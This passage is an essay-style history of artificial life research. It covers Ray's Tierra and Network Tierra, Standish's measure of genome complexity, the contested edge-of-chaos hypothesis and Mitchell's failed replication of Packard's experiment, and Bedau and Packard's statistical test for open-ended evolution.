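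By then he had left the field. He had quit Los Alamos in 1991, fed up with the struggle for research money, and started a company with Norman Packard to predict financial markets. His reasons had nothing to do with doubts about artificial life, and he hoped to return to research on complex systems. He later did, though mostly to study economies. The University of Oxford's *Professor J. Doyne Farmer* lists his current research as economics, including technological progress, and puts theoretical biology among his past interests. In the Lux Capital interview, which was about an economics book, he compared the complexity of brains, organisms and economies, but the 1990 forecast did not come up. He does not seem to have withdrawn it, though he would have had little reason to do so in that interview.

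## Tierra and the promise of open-ended evolution

When Thomas Ray announced Tierra, he quoted Farmer and Belin on the need for self-copying programs that keep evolving, and for a while Tierra seemed to meet that need. Ray was a biologist at the University of Delaware who had spent fifteen years doing research in tropical rain forests. He recalled in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that a stranger playing Go at Harvard had once told him that a program could copy itself. Ray immediately thought that copying with errors should lead to evolution, but he had no idea how computers worked, and he didn't buy one until 1988.

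In October 1989 Ray took the idea to New Mexico, where Langton, Farmer and two colleagues were sceptical. They told him computer languages were too "brittle", so random changes to a program would produce only junk. Ray thought the same argument would apply to genes, since most mutations are harmful too. He went home and wrote the program, expecting to spend years improving the design. In his words, "all hell broke loose" when he first let it run freely, on the night of 3 January 1990.

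### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer nobody has built. This let Ray design a machine language whose programs could survive mutation. It also made the experiment safe, because those programs are harmless data on a real computer. Each creature is a short program whose instructions are both its body and its genes. The creatures share a block of memory called the soup, which usually has room for 60,000 instructions. Each creature has a virtual processor that carries out its instructions one by one.

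Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, borrowed two features from molecular biology to make Tierra's language less brittle. One was a small vocabulary. Ordinary machine code contains numbers, such as the address of another piece of code, and a mutation can change a number into any of a vast range of others. Tierra's language has 32 instructions and no numbers, so a mutation always produces another valid instruction.

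The other feature was template addressing. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. When a processor reaches a jump instruction followed by 0001, it searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and continues from there. Proteins bind in a similar way, by drifting until their shapes fit, without using coordinates.

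The operating system does the rest:

- It protects memory. A creature can write only in its own block and in one other that it has claimed for its offspring, but it can read and run code belonging to its neighbours.
- It shares out processing time. A routine called the slicer gives each creature a turn. If all turns are equally long, short creatures have an advantage, because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could remove this advantage by making turns proportional to length.
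- It kills creatures. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing whichever creature is at the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and a creature moves up faster if its instructions produce errors.
- It causes mutations. It flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions carried out, and a bit in newly copied code about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two instead of one.

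A creature in Tierra has to copy itself, and it succeeds only by leaving more copies than others do. In most evolutionary programs of the time, the programmer instead wrote a rule for scoring candidates, and the software copied the winners. Ray thought selection of that kind could never be as creative as natural selection.

### The first runs

Ray began each run with one hand-written creature, an 80-instruction program called the ancestor. It finds the markers at its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its size. Then it claims a block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy with its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps. Roughly 375 creatures fill the soup after about 400,000 steps, which Ray's laptop could run in about two minutes.

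Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps, and Ray showed how a single mutation could produce one. Just past the middle of the ancestor, the marker 1100 shows where the copying code begins, and 1110 marks the creature's end. If a mutation turns the third digit of the first marker into a 1, the creature's measuring code stops there and gives a size of 45. The creature then copies only its first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying code, so the offspring can't reproduce alone. But its search for the missing code extends into its neighbours, and if a normal creature lies close enough (usually within 200 to 400 instructions), the parasite's processor runs that creature's copying code instead.

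The 45-instruction creature was a parasite, and it could appear in one step, without gradual shortening. People often mistakenly say that the ancestor shrank to this size. Creatures that could reproduce on their own did become shorter in other runs, where Ray favoured small size. The smallest that Ray reported, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992), had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps.

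Once parasites appeared, defences against them began to spread. Some creatures with 79 instructions were immune. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite soon died out, although it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. One 51-instruction parasite could overcome the immunity, but 14 others of the same length could not.

Other creatures, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's address and size, and the processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors were close relatives, and some 61-instruction creatures appeared among them that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each used a marker at the end of its neighbour. Cheaters followed, one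 of them only 27 instructions long. They sat between two cooperating neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

Ray had not planned any of this, and some other results were odder. When he turned mutation off, the creatures kept evolving, apparently because parasites made faulty copies that mixed code from different creatures. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, he found a creature that used loop unrolling, a standard programming trick. After copying each instruction, the ancestor checks whether it has finished. This descendant copied three instructions between checks, which helped reduce the processor cycles needed to copy each instruction from ten to six.

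Parasites also helped keep the soup diverse. Ray started one experiment with 20 sizes of host and no mutation, and after 30 million steps only eight sizes were left. When he repeated it with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite.

The parasites were emergent in Bedau's weak sense, since Ray had to run the program to find them. Ray used a test by the theorist Peter Cariani, who counted something as emergent when it no longer fitted the observer's model of the system. On this view, new standards of success are the hardest kind of emergence to achieve. Ray thought Tierra had achieved this because a creature at first did well only by copying itself efficiently, but later also had to resist its neighbours. This is a fair description of what happened and the strongest part of his case.

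### What Ray claimed

Ray wrote in 1991 that Tierra had produced "rapidly diversifying communities of self-replicating organisms exhibiting open-ended evolution by natural selection". He hoped to start a burst of evolution in a computer like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared more than 500 million years ago. He said that Tierra still fell far short of this.

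Ray contrasted Tierra with simulations such as Jefferson's foxes and rabbits, in which every gene comes from a list the programmer wrote in advance. Tierra was open-ended in the sense that nobody had listed the hyper-parasites. But open-ended evolution in the stronger sense has to keep producing new kinds of creature, and Ray had much less evidence for that. His longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion steps, and gave each creature turns proportional to its length. Creatures of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then creatures of about 400 to 800 instructions took over within a million or two steps. In the paper where he claimed open-ended evolution, Ray also reported the first sign of a plateau, which was that he had not yet seen any of these communities move to a substantially different range of sizes after that.

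Ray also had a theoretical reason for optimism. Languages like Tierra's can express any computation, so he thought that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity". But the language's power shows only that complex creatures are possible in Tierra, and evolution might never produce them. Conway's Game of Life can also express any computation, yet most random patterns on its grid soon settle into fixed or repeating patterns.

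Ray said he would consider a system living if it was "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution". If evolution in Tierra was bound to stop, his creatures did not meet his own definition of life.

### A reserve for digital organisms

By 1995 Ray was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wrote that the main obstacle was the simplicity of Tierra's world. A program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly would always beat a more complicated one that took longer to copy. "There is just no need to do anything more complicated", he wrote.

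Ray's solution was to spread Tierra over the internet. Volunteers on thousands of machines would donate spare processing time, and the amount available would vary with their habits. Creatures that could sense where processing time was plentiful would have an advantage. Ray imagined them migrating around the planet every day to stay on the night side, where the computers' owners were asleep. To do this they would need sensors and a way to coordinate them, so he expected the creatures to have many cells with different jobs.

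Ray didn't think the network would have to supply all the complexity. Some tropical rain forests grow on clean white sand, with little else but air, water and sunlight, yet they contain hundreds of thousands of species, mostly adapted to one another. He hoped that the network would start evolution in the right direction and that the creatures would then become a complicated environment for each other, producing a digital Cambrian explosion. People could domesticate the useful creatures, as farmers had domesticated wild corn, and sterilise them before selling them as software.

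Ray called it an open question whether evolution could reach such complexity in computers. He said nobody knew how long it would take, though a few years should give a sense of the possibilities. His optimism depended on the idea that Cambrian explosions are a general feature of evolving systems, which was little more than a hope because his only example was the history of life on Earth.

The first tests went badly. Ray's team ran Tierra on about 140 machines for a few days at a time, in late 1996 and January 1997. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes the starting creature, which had ten cells, each a separate stream of instructions running from a shared genome. Two cells did the copying, while the other eight collected data on different machines so that the creature could choose where to move or send its offspring. In every test, evolution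 eliminated the sensory cells, and creatures that scattered their offspring at random did better. *Non-functional Sensory System*, from Ray's later report on the project, describes a typical descendant that used only 125 bytes of its 4,352-byte genome.

Then Joseph Hart, a programmer who worked with Ray, found bugs in the sensory code. The team began a new test on 3 November 1997, and Ray soon told a reporter that "our first goal has been met" (*Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*). Ray (1998) reported in *Functional Sensory System* that the sensory cells survived indefinitely once the bugs were fixed, so the earlier failure was at least partly a software fault. Their survival is also decent evidence that the sensors were useful, since evolution had removed them when they didn't work. Some genes had also duplicated, with one copy active in the copying cells and the other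 in the sensory cells, and the copies gradually diverged. Biologists think complex genomes evolved this way.

Ray's second goal was a large increase in complexity. *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) reported that the sensory cells had split into two groups with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Ray had defined success as three or more types, so this result just qualified. He called it a first indication that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase behind the Cambrian explosion. It was the right kind of evidence, but a human body has hundreds of cell types, and one additional type doesn't show whether a fourth would follow.

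The project never produced the explosion Ray had hoped for. According to Grow by Ginkgo (2021), a magazine that interviewed him, the network version ran into trouble because the creatures reproduced so quickly that the bandwidth cost too much.

### Standish's measurement

Tierra's creatures sometimes grew longer, but a longer genome need not be a more complex one, any more than a book becomes more complex when the printer adds blank pages. Russell Standish, a computing specialist at the University of New South Wales, wanted to measure complexity directly. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, defined it as the amount of information a genome needs in order to produce its behaviour. For a genome of fixed length, his definition amounts to

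C = L − log₃₂ M

where L is the number of instructions and M is the number of genomes of that length that behave identically. Suppose a genome has three instructions and the third makes no difference. Then 32 genomes behave identically, the logarithm is 1, and the complexity is 2. Instructions that do nothing useful add nothing to the total, however many there are.

Deciding which genomes behave identically is hard because a creature's behaviour in Tierra depends on its neighbours. Standish took creatures from a run of six billion steps and tested them against each other in pairs. He counted creatures that had the same effects on every opponent as one type, which left 26 types. An 80-instruction creature with a complexity of 60 has 32²⁰ equivalents, so he could not check every variant of each genome. He looked at variants up to two mutations away and estimated the rest. Even this took nearly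 eight years of processor time, spread over many processors for about three months.

The slicer in this run gave turns proportional to length, so long creatures were at no disadvantage. Five of the 26 types give an idea of the results:

| First appeared (millions of steps) | Length (instructions) | Complexity (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 45 | 37 |
| 359 | 236 | 64 |
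| 3,321 | 397 | 34 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26 |

Standish found no sign that complexity had increased, although some creatures had reached 526 instructions by 1.4 billion steps. His figures even suggest that it fell. The ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand, was the most complex of all 26 types, and the nine types that appeared after two billion steps scored between 26 and 44. A cruder method, which counts only the instructions where any mutation changes the behaviour, gives similar results, with 62 for the ancestor and at most 37 for the nine late types.

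Standish's result comes from one run, which he said was not especially long. Complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused parts of the genome. His measure also applies to individual creatures, whereas Ray thought it arguable that the community as a whole became more complex before it stopped changing. A system could also, in principle, keep producing new creatures that were no more complex than the old ones. Bedau and Packard tried to measure novelty itself with their activity statistics. Still, Ray had promised both diversity and complexity, and Standish's result is good evidence that individual creatures were not becoming more complex.

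### Why evolution stopped

Selection for short programs explains Tierra's 22-instruction creature well, but it is a poor explanation for the general plateau. When all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage, and creatures shrink until they can shrink no further. But evolution still reached a plateau when Ray removed this pressure. When he favoured large creatures instead, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and then stopped. One run did produce genomes longer than 23,000 instructions, but Standish's run shows that a longer genome is not necessarily more complex.

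Mutation may have limited the length of genomes. At the rates Ray used, copying 800 instructions introduces between about 0.3 and 0.8 errors, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the ancestor. Two communities died out soon after their dominant creatures grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted". But errors do harm only in instructions that matter, and Standish's creatures never had more than about 70 instructions' worth of those. The mutation rate would probably have allowed several times as many. Mutation could therefore have stopped genomes from growing without being the reason that complexity stayed so low.

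The soup may have been too small for complex creatures to evolve, but Ray was sure that enlarging it would not be enough on its own. The original soup held a few hundred creatures of under 100 instructions each, and Ray pointed out that one very complex individual might fill it. It would have had room for only about 40 creatures of 800 instructions, and in a population that small, luck can easily outweigh a slight advantage. Ray gave no experiment to show that a larger soup would not be enough, but the earlier argument about short programs supports him. If a simple copier outcompetes everything else in a small soup, it should also do so in a large one.

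The instruction set may also have held evolution back. Ray admitted in 1991 that it was "certainly not very powerful", apart from the features he had added to help evolution. But there is some evidence that it was not the only barrier. When Ray repeated one experiment, changing only the random numbers, creatures shrank to 22 instructions in the best run but got stuck at 27 and 30 in others. The instruction set allowed a 22-instruction creature in every run, but evolution did not always produce one. A different instruction set might make good designs easier to reach, so it could still be part of the problem. When Ray tried another one, creatures shrank from 82 instructions to 24, a similar result. That experiment tested shrinking, though, so a different instruction set might still be better for growth.

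The explanation with the most support is that the environment was too simple. Standish reported this as the usual view, and Ray gave the same explanation in 1995. A creature in Tierra has nothing to do except copy itself and deal with its neighbours, and once it does both well it has little left to improve. The best evidence comes from Avida, a similar system, where creatures became more complex when researchers rewarded them for doing arithmetic. Ray's rain forest is a good reason to doubt this explanation, because the species there kept adapting to each other even though they lived on bare sand. Tierra's creatures also adapted to each other for a while, and nobody has explained why this stopped in Tierra but not in the forest.

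In Network Tierra, Ray changed the size of the world, its variety, the instruction set and the starting creature all at once. This produced one extra cell type, but we can't tell which change helped, or which of the remaining limits mattered most. Changing one thing at a time might have settled the matter. Based on the evidence, I would put most weight on the environment, but I'm very uncertain.

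### How the claim lapsed

Ray repeated the 1991 claim almost word for word in 1992. In 1993 he described a virtual Cambrian explosion as his "biggest goal", and in 1995 he wrote about the obstacle to reaching it. In January 1997 he said in *Network Tierra* that the original system had shown "only modest increases in complexity". A 1999 paper he wrote with H. Suzuki was called "Several Conditions to Cause Open-ended Evolution", so by then he treated open-ended evolution as something researchers still had to bring about.

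Ray described Tierra's limits most plainly in 2000, when he wrote that after a long period of rich evolution it "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He added that individual creatures generally did not become more complex, and that evolution in computers had "a very limited record of accomplishments". If the potential of digital evolution turned out to be ten orders of magnitude below that of natural evolution, he wrote, it would "lose its luster", and he saw no evidence yet either way. He did not mention that he had once reported open-ended evolution in Tierra, but anyone who read both papers could see that he no longer believed that claim.

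After that, Ray gradually moved on to other work. Ray, *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, lists many papers on Tierra from the 1990s and few after 2003. The last research paper on Tierra, from 2010, is about how predation keeps species diverse. By then Ray had worked on simulated snake-like robots and was starting to publish on psychedelic drugs and the mind.

He still believed that his creatures had been alive. When Grow by Ginkgo asked him about it, he answered "Absolutely". But his definition of life had become easier to satisfy. In 1991 he required a living system to be capable of open-ended evolution, whereas thirty years later he counted "anything that self-replicates and evolves".

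## The edge of chaos as a law of emergence

Ray never established which missing condition had stopped evolution in Tierra. Langton and Norman Packard had a more general idea, that complex behaviour arises in a narrow zone between order and disorder, which Packard named the edge of chaos. A crystal is too rigid for anything new to happen in it, and a hot gas changes too much for any pattern to last.

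The claim was about emergence in the weak sense, where simple parts follow simple rules and an ability to compute appears in the whole. It was meant to give researchers a way to predict where to find such abilities.

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, argued that to compute, a system has to store information, transmit it, and let the stored and transmitted information change each other. A frozen system can store information but not transmit it, and a chaotic one soon scrambles what it stores. Langton therefore expected computation to appear near a phase transition, a change of state like melting. He thought life might have begun near one, and that evolution might be the process by which organisms learned to stay there. The biologist Stuart Kauffman similarly wrote, in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order*, that the genetic systems that control development,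 in organisms from ferns to humans, all appear to be ordered but close to the edge of chaos.

### Rule tables and lambda

Langton tested the idea on cellular automata, the family of grids that includes the Game of Life. A cellular automaton's rule table gives a cell's next state for every arrangement of states that the cell and its neighbours can have. The table below is for a row of cells that can be 0 or 1. Each cell's next state is whichever state is more common among itself and the cells on either side.

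| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell's next state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Langton picked one state as "quiescent", here 0, and defined lambda as the share of entries that lead to any other state:

λ = (K^N − n) / K^N

K is the number of states, N is the number of cells in the neighbourhood (including the cell itself), and n is the number of entries that lead to the quiescent state. In this table K is 2, N is 3 and n is 4, so lambda is (8 − 4)/8, or 0.5. The Game of Life has a nine-cell neighbourhood, so its table has 512 entries. Of these, 140 lead to a living cell, which gives a lambda of about 0.27.

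When lambda is 0, every cell enters the quiescent state after one step. As lambda rises, the rule table becomes more mixed until all states are equally common in it, which happens at 0.5 for two states. Above 0.5, the table becomes more uniform again, with 1s in the majority, so a two-state automaton should have two critical values, one on each side of 0.5.

Langton ran automata with four states and five-cell neighbourhoods on a ring of 128 cells, and raised lambda by changing a few entries in the rule table at a time. At 0.05, all activity died out after about two steps. At 0.20, the cells settled into a repeating pattern within 10 steps. Settling took about 60 steps at 0.40 and almost 1,000 at 0.45, and at about 0.50 it could take arbitrarily long. Above that, the cells' behaviour came to look random, and did so faster as lambda rose towards 0.75. The middle values of lambda, where settling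 took longest, also produced the most complicated structures, some of which moved along the ring and collided.

These results had two weaknesses as evidence about computation. Lambda describes how rules behave on average, and two rules with the same lambda can behave very differently. Langton warned that lambda works poorly for small rule tables, and he used tables with at least 1,024 entries. He also measured only how the automata behaved, without checking whether those near the transition were any better at computation.

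### Packard's experiment

Packard had tried to check this in 1988, using an early version of Langton's idea. He gave cellular automata the task of turning every cell in a ring of 0s and 1s to 1 if more than half started as 1, and to 0 if fewer than half did. This would be trivial for a program that could count the whole ring. But each cell in Packard's automata updated based on only seven cells, itself and three on either side, so information had to travel a long way for the ring to reach the right answer.

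A neighbourhood of seven two-state cells gives 128 table entries, so a string of 128 bits can represent any rule. Packard bred these strings with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It started with random rules spread evenly across all values of lambda. In each generation it ran each rule on many starting patterns and scored the rule by the fraction of cells that ended in the correct state. It then threw out the worst rules and replaced them with mutated combinations of the others.

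After 100 generations, most of the rules had clustered around lambda values of 0.23 and 0.83. Packard had separately measured how fast a small disturbance spreads through automata with different lambda values. This put the transitions to chaos at about 0.25 and 0.80, which seemed an impressive match. He concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos when it has to produce complex computation.

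### The 1993 repetition

Five years later, Melanie Mitchell and Peter Hraber of the Santa Fe Institute and James Crutchfield, a physicist at Berkeley, repeated the experiment as closely as they could (*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, 1993). They used a population of 100 rules, a ring of 149 cells, and 300 new starting patterns in each generation. The best 50 rules survived unchanged, and the program made the other 50 by combining pairs of parents and flipping about four bits in each new rule. They ran this 30 times, for 100 generations each.

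Mitchell and colleagues' rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, much closer to one half than Packard's. Only 5 of their 3,000 rules fell in the ranges around the critical values, where about two-thirds of Packard's had fallen. The pattern held when they extended 16 of the runs to 300 generations and when they gave credit only for completely correct answers. Packard's program had discouraged new rules that were too similar to existing ones, and the pattern also held when Mitchell and colleagues blocked such rules.

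They did not have all the details of Packard's program, so they could not be sure why his results differed, but they suspected its extra randomness. Packard had used a much higher mutation rate and had regularly added new random rules, which may have kept his population from settling on better ones. The failed replication alone would leave the matter unresolved, but there was also a mathematical reason to expect the 1993 result.

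### Why good rules should lie near one half

In the majority task, swapping every 0 and 1 in the starting pattern also swaps the correct answer. Suppose a rule has a lambda of 0.25, so three-quarters of its table entries lead to 0. For some starting patterns with slightly more 1s than 0s, the first step will reduce the number of 1s. If this leaves the 1s in the minority, a rule that is otherwise good at the task will go on to turn every cell to 0, which is wrong. The same thing happens in reverse when lambda is above one half. The further lambda is from one half, the more patterns cause this mistake.

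Good rules for this task should therefore have a lambda near 0.5, which is in the middle of the chaotic region by Packard's measurements. The best rule known at the time, which Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed for a different purpose, has a lambda of exactly 0.5. It scored about 98%, while the best evolved rules in the 1993 experiment reached 95%. It doesn't behave chaotically, which shows how little one can infer about an individual rule from its lambda.

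Random changes, as well as selection, tend to push a population of rules towards a lambda of 0.5, because there are about 16 million times as many 128-entry tables with that value as with a lambda of 0.25. When Mitchell and colleagues turned selection off, most of the population still drifted to around 0.5 by the tenth generation. Some of the clustering in their main experiment would therefore have happened regardless of how well the rules performed.

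The two peaks, with a dip between them, came from a mediocre strategy that evolution could not get past, not from the edge of chaos. Some of the evolved rules turned everything to 0 unless the ring contained a large block of 1s, in which case they expanded the block until it filled the ring. This usually works, because large blocks of 1s are more likely when 1s are in the majority. It works best with a lambda slightly below one half, because such a rule is less likely to create a large block of 1s by accident. Other rules did the reverse and had a lambda slightly above one half. Each run settled on one version, 14 on the low side and 16 on the high side, and then stopped improving.

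A companion paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, rejects the claim that any rule capable of complex computation must have a lambda near a critical value. They had not disproved the looser claim that such rules are, on average, more common near the transition, and they thought nobody had defined it well enough to test. But Packard's was the only published experiment that directly linked lambda to computing ability in cellular automata, so even the looser claim had lost its main experimental support.

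### "A moving target"

One defence of Langton is that his critics misread him. He mostly used "computation" to mean universal computation, the ability to run any program given the right starting pattern. The majority task instead requires doing one fixed job from every starting pattern. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that Langton seemed more concerned with universal computation, but they read him as implying that both kinds of computation need the same conditions, such as activity that takes a long time to settle.

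The defence fits Langton's paper, which discusses at length how to build a computer inside a cellular automaton. One can be built in the Game of Life, whose lambda is close to the critical value. But one example can't establish a general link, as Langton acknowledged. The defence also means giving up Packard's experiment as evidence, since it used the majority task too.

Restricting the claim to universal computation also makes it less relevant to life. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that universal computation may appear only from specially engineered starting patterns, which a natural system would almost never start from. They doubted that evolution pushes organisms towards it. In an online note, *The Edge of Chaos*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the related objection that bacteria need to digest lactose when there is nothing else to eat, and that the flow of information through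 their genes matters only if it helps them do things like that.

Langton responded by changing how he measured complexity. Gutowitz and Langton (1995), in *Mean field theory of the Edge of Chaos*, asked whether there was an edge of chaos at all, and cited both critical papers. They proposed measuring complexity by convergence time, or how long an automaton takes to settle down. They also offered a way to reduce the variability that had made lambda unreliable.

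Mitchell complained that the idea's supporters kept changing the definition in response to criticism. "It's a moving target," she told the journalist John Horgan (Horgan 1995, *From Complexity to Perplexity*). Her complaint seems right about the claim as a whole, but a little harsh on the change of measure. Langton had said in 1990 that lambda was not necessarily the best parameter, and replacing a poor measure is a normal part of research. But evidence for the old version doesn't carry over to the new one, so somebody would have to show that automata with long convergence times are better at computing.

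In *A Dynamical Pattern* (Langton, 1996), Langton still held the general idea that information processing gains a foothold in physical systems at phase transitions. He compared the search for the link between physics and information to the search for the Holy Grail. He said he had not found it, but "I do think I've found the mountain range it's located in".

Mitchell and colleagues challenged this claim openly, publishing their results in the journal *Complex Systems* under a title that named the idea they were criticising. Two of them worked at the institute where Langton directed the artificial life programme. Packard answered their questions about his unpublished methods, and they thanked both him and Langton for helpful discussions. The Santa Fe Institute's press later included the paper in a collection of foundational work. In *Life and Computation*, his introduction to the paper, Ackley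 called the episode "a common science story": Langton made a conjecture, Packard found support for it, and others could not replicate that support. Ackley thought Packard's contribution had been key, and it did give the critics something definite to test.

### What survived, and later uses

Some narrower results still stand. Very low and very high values of lambda do predict orderly behaviour. William Wootters and Langton found evidence of a sharp transition, at a lambda of about 0.27, in one class of automata with infinitely many states. Crutchfield himself had found a link between computation and the onset of chaos in the logistic map, a simple equation, often used to model population growth, that becomes chaotic as one number in it increases. He and Karl Young showed that describing the patterns it produces suddenly requires a more powerful kind of machine at the point where chaos begins.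 The link therefore holds in at least one system, but that is far from enough to establish a general law.

There is also evidence against Kauffman's version for genes. *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (2023) measured how disturbances spread through models of processes in cells, and found that the models were ordered and not near the edge. Real cells might differ from the models, but Kauffman's case also rested largely on models. The abstract calls the finding "contrary to current theory", so the idea evidently still had considerable support thirty years after the 1993 papers.

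Machine learning researchers have since used the phrase too. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained language models to predict different cellular automata of the simplest kind, with eight-entry tables like the one above, then tested the models on other tasks, including reasoning problems and predicting chess moves. Models trained on automata with more complex behaviour did better. Those trained on very orderly automata did worse, as did many of those trained on very chaotic ones.

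This result is about training data. Learning to predict a complicated pattern may teach a model something it can use elsewhere, while a repetitive pattern offers little to learn and a random-looking one may be too hard. But Langton's claim was about which systems can compute, and the experiment did not test whether the automata near the edge were better computers, or whether the language models were themselves near an edge of chaos. It also gives little support to lambda, since Langton had warned that lambda was only roughly correlated with behaviour in automata this small. Researchers are still exploring cellular automata as a way to train language models. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), for example, concerns automata whose rules are small neural networks.

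*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* also cites a 1993 study of evolving cellular automata as finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable of complex tasks. This appears to be the paper by Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, who found the opposite. Shalizi predicted in *The Edge of Chaos* that news of problems with the idea would spread much more slowly than the idea itself, and so far he seems to be right.

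## The statistical test for open-ended evolution

Packard's work with Bedau on measuring evolution has lasted better than his experiment on the edge of chaos. Tierra had shown that evolution in a computer could produce surprises and then stop, but there was no agreed way to tell when it had stopped. Ray judged by his creatures' sizes and observed behavior, and another observer might have chosen a different stopping point. In 1992 Bedau and Packard proposed a set of counts called evolutionary activity statistics, and by 1998 they had used them to build a test that any evolving system could pass or fail. Bullock and Bedau later called the approach perhaps unique within artificial life, because it came from the field itself, had lasted, and was still developing.

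### Counting what lasts

Useful innovations tend to last. Creatures pass on a mutation that helps them, whereas a harmful one usually disappears soon. How long an innovation has lasted is therefore a rough sign of how useful it has been.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned this into arithmetic. The researcher first chooses a component, which is whatever unit they want to track, such as a gene, a whole genome or a family of related species. Every component gets a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which the component exists. Five quantities follow:

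- The activity of component i, written aᵢ(t), is the reading on its counter at time t, or zero if the component has died out.
- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present, meaning those with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total activity is the sum of the counters: A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t).
- Mean activity is the total divided by diversity: Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t).
- New activity covers only components that have just lasted long enough to look useful, with counters between a₀ and a₁: A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), summed over those components alone.

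Suppose a population contains three genomes. X is there from the start, Y appears at step 2 and dies out after step 3, and Z appears at step 3. Suppose also that lasting three steps is enough to suggest a genome is useful, so a₀ and a₁ are both 3.

| Step | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
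| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

Y adds to diversity for two steps but never to new activity, because it dies out too soon. X counts as new at step 3 and Z at step 5. If X and Z then survived forever and nothing else appeared, mean activity would rise by one at every step even though evolution had stopped. New activity would stay at zero, so the test uses both measures.

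A component can also last by luck. To measure the effect of luck, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run but no natural selection. Bedau and colleagues set a₀ and a₁ just below and above the activity level that was equally common in the two runs, and subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's.

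Under the test, a quantity counts as unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would have no ceiling. The definition also applies to the limit of an infinite run, so any verdict from an actual run is an extrapolation.

### Fossils and Echo

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to the fossil record and to Echo, a simulated world by the computer scientist John Holland. Echo's agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with, and they pay a regular tax in resources. The fossil data came from two catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. The results fell into three classes:

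| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates, or with few interactions and a low tax |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interactions and a higher tax |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil families since the Cambrian explosion |

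Echo's diversity levelled off at every setting Bedau and colleagues tried. The group had earlier found no lasting growth in a system similar to Tierra or in Packard's world of foraging agents. They suspected that no existing artificial system had unbounded activity, and they ranked building one "among the very highest priorities" of artificial life. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* later reported bounded diversity in another simulation, Ecolab, and traced it to how mutation worked in that system.

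The comparison was less even than the table suggests. The fossils had no shadow, because Bedau and colleagues assumed that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace. That assumption is reasonable, but it means every family in the record counted as a success. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which would make diversity appear to rise even if it hadn't. The result that Echo failed the test is therefore more secure than the result that life passed it.

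### Maley's toy models

A year later, Carlo Maley at the University of New Mexico became the first to claim that a model had passed the test, though he didn't think much of the result. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes four very simple models on a grid of 256 by 256 squares, where each species had a genome of 32 bits. In the first, species spread into empty squares and mutated without any selection. Diversity grew steadily, but the model behaved just like its shadow. The second rewarded species for being unlike their neighbours, and its new activity dwindled.

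In the third model, every square contained a host with its own fixed string of 32 bits, and parasites spread from square to square. A parasite did better the more of its bits matched the host's. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose until Maley stopped the run with half the grid full. He called the model the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. In the fourth model the hosts evolved too, and he thought it also passed the test.

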